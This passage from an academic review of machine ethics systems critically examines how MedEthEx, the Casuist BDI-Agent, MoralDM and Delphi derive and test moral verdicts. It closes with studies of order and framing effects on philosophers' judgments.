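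Refusal of treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for, was the most contested of the four areas. The team had chosen medical ethics in 2006 partly because its experts agreed more than those in other fields. In 2014 Anderson and Anderson called the refusal dilemma ethically sensitive and said people were less likely to expect an autonomous system to operate there. By their own rule about disagreement, a machine should not act alone on the contested cases. MedEthEx could still advise on them, but a doctor would need to know that ethicists might disagree with its answer.

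## The Casuist BDI-Agent: verdicts calculated from ratings of pleasure and displeasure

MedEthEx and GenEth needed an ethicist to supply the verdict for every training case. In 2009 Ali Reza Honarvar and Nasser Ghasem-Aghaee, two computer engineers at Iranian universities, proposed an agent that would calculate its own verdicts from the pleasure and displeasure its actions caused. They introduced the agent in one paper, used it to derive ethical codes for selling in another, and built a neural network to judge whether an action is permissible in a third.

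The design starts from a *belief-desire-intention agent* (BDI agent), a program that stores beliefs, goals and commitments to act, and uses them to choose its actions. In *Casuist BDI-Agent*, Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee (2009) added case-based reasoning, so the agent could also use a record of how its earlier actions had turned out.

### Repeating what went well

In *Using CBR for Eliciting Applied Ethics of a Domain*, the paper on selling, Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee set out the agent's procedure as a loop:

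1. The agent reads its current beliefs, desires and intentions, along with the situation it faces.
2. It searches its memory for a similar past case.
3. If it finds one with an action rated ethical, it repeats that action.
4. If it finds no similar case, or finds one with an action rated unethical, it chooses an action that suits its goals, avoiding the one that went badly.
5. After acting, it calculates an ethical rating from the feedback of the people affected, then stores the situation, the action and the rating as a new case.

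Step 4 contains no moral check. The seller's only goal in the example is to increase its income, so in an unfamiliar situation it does whatever seems likely to sell more. It has to treat a customer badly before it can learn that the treatment was bad. Even then, it learns to avoid only that action, and the next most profitable one may be just as dishonest. This would do little damage in a simulation, but Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee also suggest that the seller could be a robot in a shop or a program in an online store, and their buyer is human.

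Step 3 has a different weakness. The agent copies the earlier action without checking for relevant differences between the two situations. Suppose it once got a good rating after failing to mention that a phone charger was an unknown brand. If a later customer wants a charger and the program counts the two sales as similar, it will again fail to mention the brand, even if this charger could damage the customer's phone. Whether it makes this mistake depends largely on how it measures similarity, but Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee don't give the details of retrieval.

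A traditional casuist would look for that kind of difference. The seller also starts with no settled cases and has to judge each new one with a formula. The formula is always the same, so it works as a principle without exceptions. An action that scores below a certain number is unethical, whatever else is true of it. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 systems, lists case-based methods among those that come closest to putting particularism into practice. In this agent, however, the cases only store the results of a general theory.

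### A sale that scored 0.04

In the worked example, a buyer wants item X, which has properties a, b and c, but the seller has only X′, which has a, b and d. X might be a jacket with a hood, deep pockets and a waterproof shell, and X′ a jacket with a hood, deep pockets and a warm lining that isn't waterproof. The seller finds no similar case in its memory. It hides the details of X′ because this would improve its chances of a sale, and the buyer buys X′.

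The buyer then rates how much pleasure or displeasure the experience gave and how long that feeling lasted, each on a scale from "none" (0) to "very high" (1) in steps of 0.2.

| | Amount | Duration | Amount × duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Average (0.6) | Average (0.6) | 0.36 |
| Displeasure | High (0.8) | Low (0.4) | 0.32 |

The formula is a version of hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory behind the Andersons' program Jeremy. It adds up pleasure multiplied by duration for everyone affected and subtracts displeasure multiplied by duration:

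Score = Σ(pleasure × duration) − Σ(displeasure × duration)

With only the buyer counted, the score is 0.36 − 0.32 = 0.04. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee then convert it into a verdict with this scale:

| Score | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 to below 0.2 | Full unethical |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | Unethical |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | So so |
| 0.6 to below 0.8 | Ethical |
| 0.8 to 1 | Full ethical |

The sale therefore comes out as "full unethical", although it gave the buyer slightly more pleasure than displeasure.

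Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee introduce these ratings with the word "suppose", so they made up the ratings as well as the situation. The example shows how the calculation works but contains no evidence about how customers react to being misled.

### How the formula and the cut-off points fix the verdict

Most people would agree that the seller acted wrongly, but the sale would have been rated "unethical" even if the buyer had felt no displeasure. The buyer's pleasure contributes 0.36, which is already in the "unethical" range before anything is subtracted. The harm done by the concealment only moved the verdict to "full unethical".

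An honest sale with the same pleasure ratings would get no better a verdict. If the customer knew exactly what the jacket could do, was fairly pleased with it for a fair length of time and had no complaints, the score would be 0.36 and the verdict "unethical". The agent would then avoid repeating an honest sale. Even without displeasure, only 6 of the 36 possible combinations of pleasure and duration reach "ethical" or better.

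The scale also doesn't cover the worst actions. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee say that the result is between 0 and 1 when one person is affected, but their formula can go as low as −1, when the buyer feels the greatest displeasure for the longest time and no pleasure. If the buyer in the example had rated the duration of displeasure "average" instead of "low", the score would have been 0.36 − 0.48 = −0.12, which has no verdict. They may have meant to count every negative score as full unethical, or to rescale the results before applying the labels. These two readings give different verdicts on the original sale, and the table shows them along with some other options.

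| Method | Score | Verdict on the concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula and scale | 0.04 | Full unethical |
| Published scale, with negative scores also full unethical | 0.04 | Full unethical |
| Same formula, five equal bands from −1 to 1 | 0.04 | So so |
| Same formula, any positive score acceptable | 0.04 | Acceptable |
| Amounts without durations, published scale | −0.2 | None |

The buyer's ratings are the same in every row. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee chose both the formula and the cut-off points, and they give no reason for where they set the cut-offs. A strict standard may be defensible, since a shop should aim to do more than leave its customers barely better off, but that would be a further moral judgment that someone would have to argue for.

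Counting more people makes the problem worse, because the formula adds up everyone's results while the scale stays the same. Suppose 20 customers buy an item because of one misleading description by an online seller, and they give the same ratings as the buyer in the example. The total is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, which falls in the "full ethical" range. With 26 customers, the total is 1.04, which is above the top of the scale. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee say that they considered only the buyer for simplicity and that counting everyone affected would make the calculation more precise, but with these cut-off points it could also reverse the verdict.

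Hedonistic act utilitarianism does not require cut-off points of this kind. Jeremy recommended the action with the highest total. To choose in the same way, the seller would need a second score, for telling the truth. If telling the truth would have lost the sale and left the customer with neither pleasure nor displeasure, honesty would score 0, and concealment would score higher. If the customer would have bought the jacket anyway and been fairly pleased with it, honesty would score 0.36, well above concealment. The example gives no score for honesty, so it does not show which action is right under the theory.

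### From one sale to a rule

Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee say that, after this sale, the agent's memory contains an ethical rule for selling. In their wording, if you want to raise your income by selling more, it is full unethical to conceal concrete information about an item's attributes.

The sale itself is narrower than that. The agent stores a description of a situation, an action and a rating, and the algorithm has no step that turns these into a general rule, so somebody has to decide which details to keep. The same case could equally support a rule against selling an item that lacks something the customer asked for, or a rule that applies only to this jacket. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee sensibly kept only the concealment, but nothing in the calculation supported that choice over the others.

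The ratings also do not show whether the buyer was upset by the deception or by getting wet. A second sale would help separate the two. If the seller admitted that the jacket was not waterproof, and a similar customer bought it and was just as unhappy in the rain, concealment would not explain the displeasure. The contrast-case method that Guarini discussed would require such a comparison before anyone blamed the concealment.

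A successful deception is a bigger problem. Suppose another customer buys the jacket, never wears it in the rain and never finds out. This customer reports high pleasure for a long time (0.8 × 0.8) and no displeasure, so the score is 0.64, the verdict is "ethical", and the agent will repeat the deception. Its memory now contains two opposite verdicts on the same act, and the published algorithm cannot resolve the conflict. GenEth would at least have flagged it. But the obvious difference between the two cases is that only one customer found out, and a lie does not become acceptable because it goes undiscovered.

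Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee did not think pleasure and displeasure were enough, so they also list the actor's responsibility and the voluntariness of the action as things to measure. For voluntariness, they turn to Wilhelmiina Hämäläinen's formulas based on Catholic ethics, in which ignorance, passion, fear, violence and habit affect how freely a person acts. They also hope to use the philosopher Diane Jeske's account of our duties to promote other people's perfection, the happiness of our friends and family, and our own future happiness. None of this enters the selling calculation, and it is doubtful that it would help much. Voluntariness concerns how much someone is to blame for an act, not whether the act was wrong, and none of Jeske's three duties obviously requires honesty with a customer.

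Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee thought that the codes philosophers propose for particular fields are too abstract to compare with an agent's behaviour, and they wanted to use the system to produce concrete ones by simulating each field. But "do not conceal the details of what you sell" is about as general as the codes they hoped to improve on. A concrete code would need to specify which details a seller must volunteer and whether answering honestly when asked is enough.

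Using the system's codes to judge artificial agents also risks circularity. If programmers simulate the buyers as well as the seller, they have to decide how much displeasure a deceived buyer will feel, and the resulting code will repeat that decision. Using real buyers would avoid this, but the formula and the scale would still turn their ratings into verdicts.

Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee call their system "preliminary and imperfect". Their paper gives one example, the sale, and no test cases. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that more than half of the work they surveyed likewise had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios.

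### The neural network

The third paper, *An artificial neural network approach for creating an ethical artificial agent* (Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee, 2009), takes a different approach to situations the agent has not met before. It describes a network, built into the reasoning of a BDI agent, that assesses whether an action is ethically permissible. An agent that could assess an action in advance would not have to mislead a customer and learn from the complaint. But it would have to predict how the customer would feel, because there would be no feedback yet.

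Their abstract says that the network takes "various effective factors" into account but does not name them. It also does not give the number of training cases, the source of the cases and their verdicts, or any results. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe the inputs as weighted features drawn from hedonistic act utilitarianism, such as the pleasure and displeasure of the agent and of other people affected. They class the system as a hybrid, meaning it combines an ethical theory chosen in advance with learning from data.

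The survey also lists the Casuist BDI-Agent among the systems tested against the judgments of non-experts, a category it explains as using ordinary people's morality as the benchmark. This is weak evidence that Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee asked ordinary people for verdicts, because the survey puts Guarini's first network in the same category, and Guarini, a philosopher, decided that network's verdicts himself.

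The source of the verdicts affects what a high score on new cases would show. If Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee calculated the verdicts with a formula like the one for selling, a high score would show only that the network had learned to imitate the formula. If people supplied them, the network could have learned something less predictable, such as how much more weight people give to displeasure than to pleasure.

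Even if people supplied the verdicts, a network that received only ratings of pleasure and displeasure would have to give the same verdict on an honest sale and a dishonest one that left their customers equally satisfied, because its inputs would be identical. It could learn to condemn the dishonest sale but not the honest one only if someone added honesty as a feature.

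## MoralDM and Delphi: verdicts taken from study participants and paid raters

MoralDM, a program from Northwestern University, took its verdicts from participants in psychology experiments rather than from a formula like the one in Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee's selling agent. In *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) wanted to model how people actually decide, including when they choose the option in which more people die. They therefore counted a verdict as correct if it matched what the participants had chosen, even if the participants had chosen badly.

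In one experiment, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a second camp instead would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants tended not to redirect the convoy. Psychologists explain such answers by *sacred values*, which people refuse to trade for anything else. Someone who holds life sacred may refuse to cause 100 deaths even to prevent 1,000.

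### How MoralDM decided about the convoy

The researchers first rewrote each scenario in simplified English. A language program, with some human help, then translated it into logical statements, for example that the order to the convoy causes 100 deaths. The program drew on a general database of 1.2 million facts about everyday things.

Dehghani and colleagues wanted to reduce what they call "tailorability", the risk that researchers encode an example in whatever way makes their program succeed. They used the same language program as other projects, which left less room for tailoring than the hand-built lists in Truth-Teller. But someone still had to write the simplified English and decide what to leave out. For instance, the simplified convoy scenario omits the remark that airplanes cannot be used, which a human reader needs to rule out feeding both camps.

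MoralDM next calculates a utility for each choice. Diverting the convoy scores 900 (1,000 saved minus 100 dead), and doing nothing scores −900. The program also checks the scenario against a list of sacred values that the researchers stored in it. It then applies one of three rules:

- If no sacred value is at stake, choose the higher utility.
- If a sacred value is at stake and the utilities are close, choose the option that does not violate it.
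- If a sacred value is at stake and the utilities are far apart, choose the higher utility.

When a case involves a sacred value, the program treats a wider range of utilities as close. Dehghani and colleagues report that it treated 900 and −900 as close and, like the participants, left the convoy alone.

Their published formula does not give this result. It treats utilities A and B as close when |A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|), where k is at most 1. Here the utilities are 900 and −900. They differ by 1,800, and the formula allows a difference of at most 900, so they are not close and the program should divert the convoy under the third rule. The program may have ignored the minus sign. But then it would treat the two utilities as equal whenever the score for doing nothing is the exact negative of the score for acting, whether 1,000 lives were at stake or a million.

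Alongside the rules, MoralDM compares the new scenario with every one it has already solved. It matches their structure, especially causes and effects, rather than their words. One stored scenario concerns a road-safety program that saves 50 lives a year in one area, when the same money could save 200 in another. MoralDM pairs the money with the convoy and the two areas with the two camps, then carries over the stored decision to change nothing. If several stored scenarios are similar enough, MoralDM picks the choice with the most support among them.

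If only one method produces an answer, MoralDM uses it. If they disagree, the rules prevail.

### Eight out of eight, and eleven out of twelve

In the first test, MoralDM matched the participants on all eight scenarios. Comparison with stored scenarios failed on three of them, once because nothing was stored yet, but the rules gave the participants' answer in all three. The second test used all 12 scenarios from a 1999 study by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron.

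| Method | Correct out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Rules alone | 8 |
| Comparison alone | 11 |
| Both together | 11 |

The comparisons helped most where the researchers' list was incomplete. MoralDM had no rule that Israelis might regard Israeli land as sacred, but it could still answer a question about settlements because the scenario resembled others, such as one about a nature preserve. The language program could not translate eight of the 12 scenarios. The researchers encoded those by hand, so most of this test lacked the safeguard against tailoring. Some of the first eight scenarios also came from the 1999 study, so the two tests do not add up to 20 separate successes.

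A larger problem is that participants chose the option with the lower utility in each of the first eight scenarios, so a program that always did the same would also have scored eight out of eight. Dehghani and colleagues report p < 0.005, roughly the chance of guessing eight coin tosses correctly (1 in 256), but random guessing is a weak baseline when all the answers are alike.

Using the participants' majority answer also discards information about how much they disagreed. A scenario that split them 55 to 45 counts the same as one that split them 95 to 5, although the first should be harder for a good model of human judgment.

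The researchers also tested how the number of stored scenarios affected the comparisons. They built 254 libraries, one for every possible selection of one to seven of the eight scenarios, and tested each library on the scenarios it lacked. Larger libraries gave more correct answers and fewer failures to answer, but the share of wrong answers did not fall. It was 18% with one stored scenario and 25% with seven, which was not a statistically significant change.

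### Matching single cases or generalizations

Seven years later, in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Blass and Forbus (2015) chose eight scenarios, in four confusable pairs, that a program could not solve by always doing nothing. In one pair, a bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests. You could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one person, or you could throw one guest onto the bomb. The numbers are the same, but participants generally accepted the first and rejected the second.

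Philosophers often explain this difference with the *principle of double effect*, which permits harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm but forbids using harm as the means. The death on the patio is a side effect, but in the second version the guest's body is the means of saving the others.

A program that looks for the most similar stored case tends to match each bomb scenario with the other one and copy the wrong verdict. Blass and Forbus therefore tried merging similar cases into generalizations. If three solved cases all involve harm as a side effect but only one involves a bomb, the side effect gets a probability of 1 and the bomb gets 1/3. The program ignores facts below a set probability, so details like the bomb are gradually excluded.

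With four stored cases, matching against single cases nearly always succeeded, but with seven it succeeded only 75% of the time. Blass and Forbus explain that the program retrieved at most three cases at a time and tried only once more if none of them fitted. With more misleading cases in the library, it could run out of attempts before reaching a good match. Matching against generalizations succeeded every time with seven stored cases.

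However, the program was exactly as accurate when it matched against every case in turn as when it used generalizations. The generalizations only saved it from searching its whole memory, which is useful when the library is large. A particularist could easily accept this result.

Blass and Forbus say their program followed the principle of double effect without being given it explicitly. But they supplied the distinction that separated the verdicts, between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. Rules written in advance classified each harm as one or the other, and Blass and Forbus attached to every solved case a justification that mentioned this classification, along with the right choice, which came from the study participants. The program also rejected any match that contradicted the known facts of the new case, so it could fail to answer but could not give a wrong answer.

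### Delphi's 1.7 million judgments

Delphi learned from far more people. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released it in October 2021, and anyone could type in a situation and get a judgment such as "It's rude". In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe it as a model of the moral judgments people make about everyday situations. They started with a language model with 11 billion parameters, already trained on a large amount of text, and trained it further on a collection they call the Commonsense Norm Bank.

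The Norm Bank contains 1,670,620 entries from five existing datasets, and almost nine-tenths of them come from Social Chemistry. Social Chemistry took situations from two Reddit forums, a collection of short stories and the *Dear Abby* advice column. Paid online workers then wrote rules of thumb about them, such as that it's rude to run a blender at 5 a.m. Each rule contains an action and a verdict on it, so the same people still supplied both cases and verdicts, as in Guarini's work, but many more people were involved.

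The 1.7 million entries represent far fewer separate judgments. Jiang and colleagues turned Social Chemistry's roughly 292,000 rules into about 1.45 million entries, roughly five per rule. They rephrased statements as questions, added background from the original situation, and reversed judgments to create statements that Delphi should reject. For example, they reversed "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" to get "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend," and included both as entries. MedEthEx's creators had similarly given their program each of their four cases in reverse.

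For Moral Stories, another of the datasets, workers received a norm and wrote one action that followed it and one that broke it, so the verdict on each action was set before the action was written. This is an efficient way to get clear examples, but researchers can't learn much from them about situations where people would disagree over what the norm requires.

### What the 92.8% measures

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi judges unseen examples correctly 92.8% of the time. This figure is the average of two scores, 91.2% and 94.3%, based on whether a majority of three raters found each of Delphi's written answers plausible. This standard is fairly generous because it is easier to accept a plausible answer than to arrive at the same one independently.

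The researchers also compared Delphi's choice among fixed categories with the labels in the Norm Bank:

| Delphi's task | Correct | Score for always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an action is good, discretionary or bad | 80.4% | 40.6% |
| Decide only whether it is bad | 93.5% | 66.1% |
| Agree or disagree with a moral statement | 98.0% | 50.0% |

"Discretionary" means the choice is up to the person. Jiang and colleagues merged it with "good" for the second row because the line between them is often unclear. Eating apples, for example, is good for you but has little moral merit. The merger removes about two-thirds of Delphi's errors. Merging the two is reasonable if the aim is to detect wrongdoing, but the higher score no longer measures whether Delphi can distinguish a kind act from one that is merely allowed.

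The best-known comparison is between Delphi's 92.8% and the 60.2% scored by GPT-3, an earlier language model from OpenAI, without any examples. Delphi's score comes from the raters, while GPT-3's is an average of its scores on the two-way tasks. When GPT-3 was given 30 examples and the raters judged its answers too, it scored 82.8%. Delphi still did clearly better, but this reduced its lead from 33 points to 10.

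The researchers then wrote 259 test cases of their own by taking simple actions and changing the circumstances. For example, mowing the lawn late at night is rude unless you live in the middle of nowhere. Delphi got 88.7% right, while GPT-3 got 75.4% with three examples and 72.6% with 30. These cases are closer to the contrasts casuists used. Delphi's success on them suggests it had learned more than a fixed verdict for each action.

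### More data, and the choices behind it

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, measured how Delphi's accuracy changed with the amount of training data. Accuracy was 86.9% with 0.1% of the training examples and 93.2% with all of them, so a thousand times more data roughly halved the errors, from 13.1% to 6.8%. A thousand cases might still not have been enough for Guarini's network, which, unlike Delphi, had no previous training on language.

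The variety of the training examples mattered as well as their number. Training on a mixture of simple actions ("speaking") and actions in context ("speaking loudly in a library") gave 89.7%, compared with 87.1% for a set seven times larger that contained only simple actions.

Using many workers also made the verdicts less dependent on one person's peculiar views, but it did not remove views that the workers shared. Jiang and colleagues describe the workers as mainly educated, white and American, and Delphi wrongly labels eating with your left hand in India as normal. More workers from the same background would probably not have changed that answer.

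Researchers still decided which situations the workers would judge. ETHICS, another of Delphi's sources, excludes divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment by design. Situations from Reddit and *Dear Abby* are more varied than Jack killing Jill, but they are the kind people post about or take to an advice columnist, so a nurse's disagreement with a patient, the subject of MedEthEx, is less likely to appear.

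The researchers also chose the answer options. Delphi classifies an action as good, discretionary or bad, with no category for "I need to know more" or "people disagree about this", which may be the most useful answers to a hard question. In some of the datasets, even the written verdicts came from lists of phrases the researchers had prepared.

### Describing morality or teaching it

Jiang and colleagues call Delphi *descriptive*, meaning that it predicts what people think is wrong without settling what is actually wrong. They trace the approach to a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, in which a theorist collects many people's judgments about cases and looks for the patterns behind them.

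Zeerak Talat and colleagues rejected this defence in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They argue that a system that gives moral judgments inevitably creates and reinforces norms, even if its training data describe people's views accurately. As they also point out, the first version of the Delphi paper bolded the outputs that three of its authors considered approximately correct, so the standard for those examples was again the researchers' own judgment.

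In a later version, Jiang and colleagues replied by distinguishing "people think abandoning babies is bad" from "abandoning babies is bad", and said that Delphi is about statements of the first kind. They accept that common opinion can support harmful arrangements and, like Rawls in his later work, want principles of justice to correct it. In 2025 they also acknowledged that some of their choices were inevitably value-laden, though they thought their method kept these to a minimum.

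The distinction is sound, but Delphi's answers do not include it. A user who asks about abandoning a baby receives a judgment on the act but is not told whose opinion it reflects. The answer "Most of our American raters would call this wrong" would have been more accurate and met part of the objection.

The researchers also went beyond describing common opinion in one of their own tests. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups and asked Delphi whether each group had each right. They counted every "no" as an error, and Delphi erred in 1.3% of cases, most often about poor or homeless people. If the aim were only to predict common opinion, a "no" that reflected a widespread prejudice would be correct. Counting it as an error is easy to defend morally, but the ground truth in this test therefore came from a declaration the researchers had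 chosen.

Delphi's developers then collected about 200,000 further judgments on questions from the public, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and trained an improved version, Delphi+. Its error rate on the same test was 0.7%. The workers saw Delphi's answer and corrected it if they thought it was wrong, which may have made them more likely to accept a doubtful one.

### When a few words change the verdict

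Guarini's network could not treat Jack differently for being ugly, because its vocabulary had no phrase for his looks. Delphi accepts ordinary sentences, so any word can affect the verdict. Jiang and colleagues list several failures of this kind:

- Practicing the drums is okay at 12:00 and 12:15 p.m. but rude at 12:30.
- Torturing a cat "in secret" is cruel, but doing it "if others don't see it" is okay.
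- Killing a bear is wrong, and so is killing a cute bear, but Delphi changes its answer for an ugly one.
- Genocide is wrong, but okay "if it creates jobs".

The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Can a Machine Learn Morality?* describes another inconsistency, which the psychologist Joseph Austerweil found. Delphi's verdict was that he should kill one person to save 100 others, but not to save 101.

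Other odd answers are at least consistent. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi labeled spending $15 on Christmas presents for your children reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. That view may be unusual, but a person could sensibly hold it, unlike the view that the 101st life makes a rescue wrong.

Delphi can fail in these ways and still score well on unseen examples, because those examples come from the same sources as its training data, and few people write to an advice column about genocide and job creation. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* argues that these failures do not count against collecting judgments from the public as such. That seems right. The workers would presumably have condemned torturing a cat regardless of how the question described the secrecy, so the fault lies in how Delphi extended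 their verdicts to new sentences.

As one remedy, Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid version of Delphi that brings back rules. It rephrases a situation, breaks it into parts and collects Delphi's judgment on each. For a killing meant to save a child, it would collect judgments on the killing, the rescue and the two together. It adds judgments from ten moral rules based on the work of the philosopher Bernard Gert, then looks for the final verdict that conflicts least with the rest. This lets it detect conflicts between verdicts, but the researchers had to choose the rules.

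Newer language models handle some rewording better, although the evidence is mixed. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) collected 129,156 judgments on everyday dilemmas from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since replaced by newer models. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial changes to the text but flipped when the point of view changed. The unstable verdicts were mostly on morally ambiguous dilemmas.

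A change in point of view is less trivial than an extra 15 minutes of drumming, because people describing their own quarrels may leave out whatever makes them look bad, and a sensible reader allows for that. But van Nuenen kept the underlying conflict the same, so a person asking for advice could get a different verdict just by telling the story differently.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. It tests whether models put living subjects first even when an object is in greater danger. In one question, rain begins to fall on an unframed watercolour and on a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat. Across 262 questions and four models, paraphrasing produced no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living subject first. The researchers had discarded any paraphrase that either of two judges found unfaithful, and they warn that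 other kinds of rewording might still have an effect. Individual verdicts could also have flipped in opposite directions, leaving the overall rate unchanged.

Stable verdicts are desirable only when the meaning stays the same. A program that ignored wording would pass every paraphrase test but miss the difference between killing a bear to save a child and killing one to please a child. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tests whether models miss such changes in meaning. It builds on an earlier finding that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated almost perfectly with people's (r = 0.95). The researchers changed the meaning of some of those scenarios by altering a few words, then compared how far people's ratings and the models' ratings moved. They expected people's ratings to move more, which would mean that the models had been responding partly to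 the familiar wording.

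## How an author's verdict became the correct answer

Guarini wrote the verdicts for his networks himself, while Delphi's developers took most of theirs from paid workers. For each system, someone also had to write the situations, choose the features the program could register, and supply the answers for the test. The table shows who did each job.

| System | Situations | Features | Training verdicts | Answers used in testing |
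|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarini's networks | Guarini | Guarini | Guarini | Guarini |
| Truth-Teller | Source not stated | McLaren and Ashley | None | Marks from five ethicists |
| SIROCCO | An engineering society's ethics board | McLaren and Ashley, and the people who encoded the cases | The board's citations | The board's citations |
| MedEthEx | The project team | The project team, using a medical ethics textbook | A book on decisions for patients, and the project's ethicist | The same book and ethicist |
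| GenEth | The ethicist using it | The same ethicist | The same ethicist | Five ethicists, one from the project |
| Casuist BDI-Agent | Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee | Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee | Their formula, applied to ratings they invented | No test |
| MoralDM | Mainly earlier psychology experiments | The researchers, with a language program | Study participants | Study participants |
| Delphi | Forum users, letter writers, paid workers and others | No fixed list | Mostly paid workers | Held-back verdicts and three raters |

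An author can influence all four columns even when other people give every verdict. Suppose a researcher doesn't want to rely on her own view of Thomson's violinist, so she asks 100 nurses whether you may disconnect yourself. She has already chosen the case and decided whether to mention the kidnapping. Forty nurses answer "permissible", 35 answer "impermissible" and 25 are unsure. She can turn these answers into a verdict in several ways:

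- If she takes the most common answer, disconnecting is permissible.
- If she requires more than half of the nurses to agree, the case has no verdict and she leaves it out.
- If she counts an act as permissible only when most nurses approve of it, disconnecting is impermissible.

If an author leaves contested cases out of the test, the program's score will probably rise, because those cases are harder to predict.

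An author's influence on the features is harder to notice. Guarini compares two cases, "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewy". The descriptions share no feature, so a network like his would have no stated similarity to use. A person might say that both acts violate someone's autonomy, but someone who had never learned that concept might condemn both and see no further similarity. An author who leaves autonomy out of the vocabulary therefore affects which cases can resemble each other, even if someone else supplies the verdicts.

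### What "correct" can mean

Guarini's larger network gave the intended verdict, "impermissible", on every test case in which someone kills to escape an imposed burden. Its answers were correct in the sense that they matched the author's labels.

"Correct" can also mean matching what a particular population would say. People persuaded by Thomson would probably call many of these killings permissible, so the same answers would be wrong as predictions of their views. Or "correct" can mean morally right, in which case the answers are correct only if abortion after rape is wrong.

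A researcher can use a list to check whether a program's answers match its author's, and a survey to check whether they match a population's. Neither match is enough to show that the answers are morally right. The Andersons name the wrongness of slavery as a settled question, but in a slaveholding society a program could have agreed with both its author and most free citizens and still been wrong about slavery.

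MoralDM only had to match a population's judgments. MedEthEx had to do more, because a health worker wants to know whether to accept a patient's refusal, and it matters little whether Susan Anderson would give the same answer. Anyone who defends using one person's verdicts has to explain how those verdicts are correct in the sense the project requires.

### Cases that seem uncontroversial

The easiest defence of treating an author's verdicts as correct is that anyone else would have given the same ones. This defence works for a case like killing Jack to make money, and there is no need to survey 1,000 people about it. The method on the Andersons' Machine Ethics website starts with such cases.

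The main evidence that other people agree with a verdict is often the author's own confidence, which is weak evidence. The author could test for agreement by removing the labels and asking 12 people from outside the project to judge the cases. If 20% of the population disagreed with a verdict, the chance that 12 randomly chosen people would all accept it is 0.8¹², or about 7%. Unanimous agreement would therefore make widespread disagreement unlikely, at least in the population they were chosen from. If all 12 were colleagues from one philosophy department, their agreement would be little evidence of what anyone else thinks.

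Agreement is also least likely on some of the cases that matter most to what a program learns. MedEthEx's verdict on the patient who believed a false rumour was the most doubtful of its four training verdicts, but it sets the rule's limit. If it were reversed and the program's other verdicts stayed the same, health workers would have to challenge every doubtful refusal that put any benefit or any avoidance of harm at stake. An author who dropped the case because it is controversial would lose the information about where that limit lies.

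### The author's expertise

If outsiders might disagree with a verdict, its author can claim to be a better judge. The biographical note in Anderson and Anderson's *Robot Be Good* describes Susan Anderson as a philosopher who specializes in applied ethics, which seems a good qualification for judging a patient's refusal of treatment.

Philosophers had already used a similar argument to protect their own methods. Experiments had shown that irrelevant details influence ordinary people's intuitions about philosophical cases. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, philosophers who used the *expertise defence* replied that nobody could assume the same about trained philosophers, and that the critics would have to test them. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) explained that the defence works only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are better,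 meaning that irrelevant factors are less likely to influence them.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested this by varying the order in which people read moral scenarios. They compared professional philosophers with academics from other fields and people outside universities. Some of the scenarios were versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person into its path.

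The order affected all three groups to a similar extent. People were more likely to judge the two versions alike if they read the footbridge version first. Order also affected philosophers' judgments about moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more blameworthy than one who gets home safely.

These philosophers may have answered too quickly or not been specialists. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, therefore tested whether expertise and reflection would reduce the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors specializing in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds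 before answering.

The participants rated two trolley-type cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). They then answered questions about disasters, in which only the wording of the options varied. In one disaster, a disease is expected to kill 800 people:

| Wording | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| "Saved" | 200 people will be saved | 1/4 chance that all 800 will be saved, 3/4 chance that nobody will be |
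| "Die" | 600 people will die | 1/4 chance that nobody will die, 3/4 chance that all 800 will |

Both programs save 200 people on average (¼ × 800 = 200), and each has the same outcomes in both rows. Even so, earlier studies had found that people tend to prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

Order and wording both substantially affected philosophers' answers, and by no less than in the comparison group. The instructions and the delay did not reduce these effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who already knew the trolley problem, said their opinions had been stable beforehand or claimed expertise on the issues in question.

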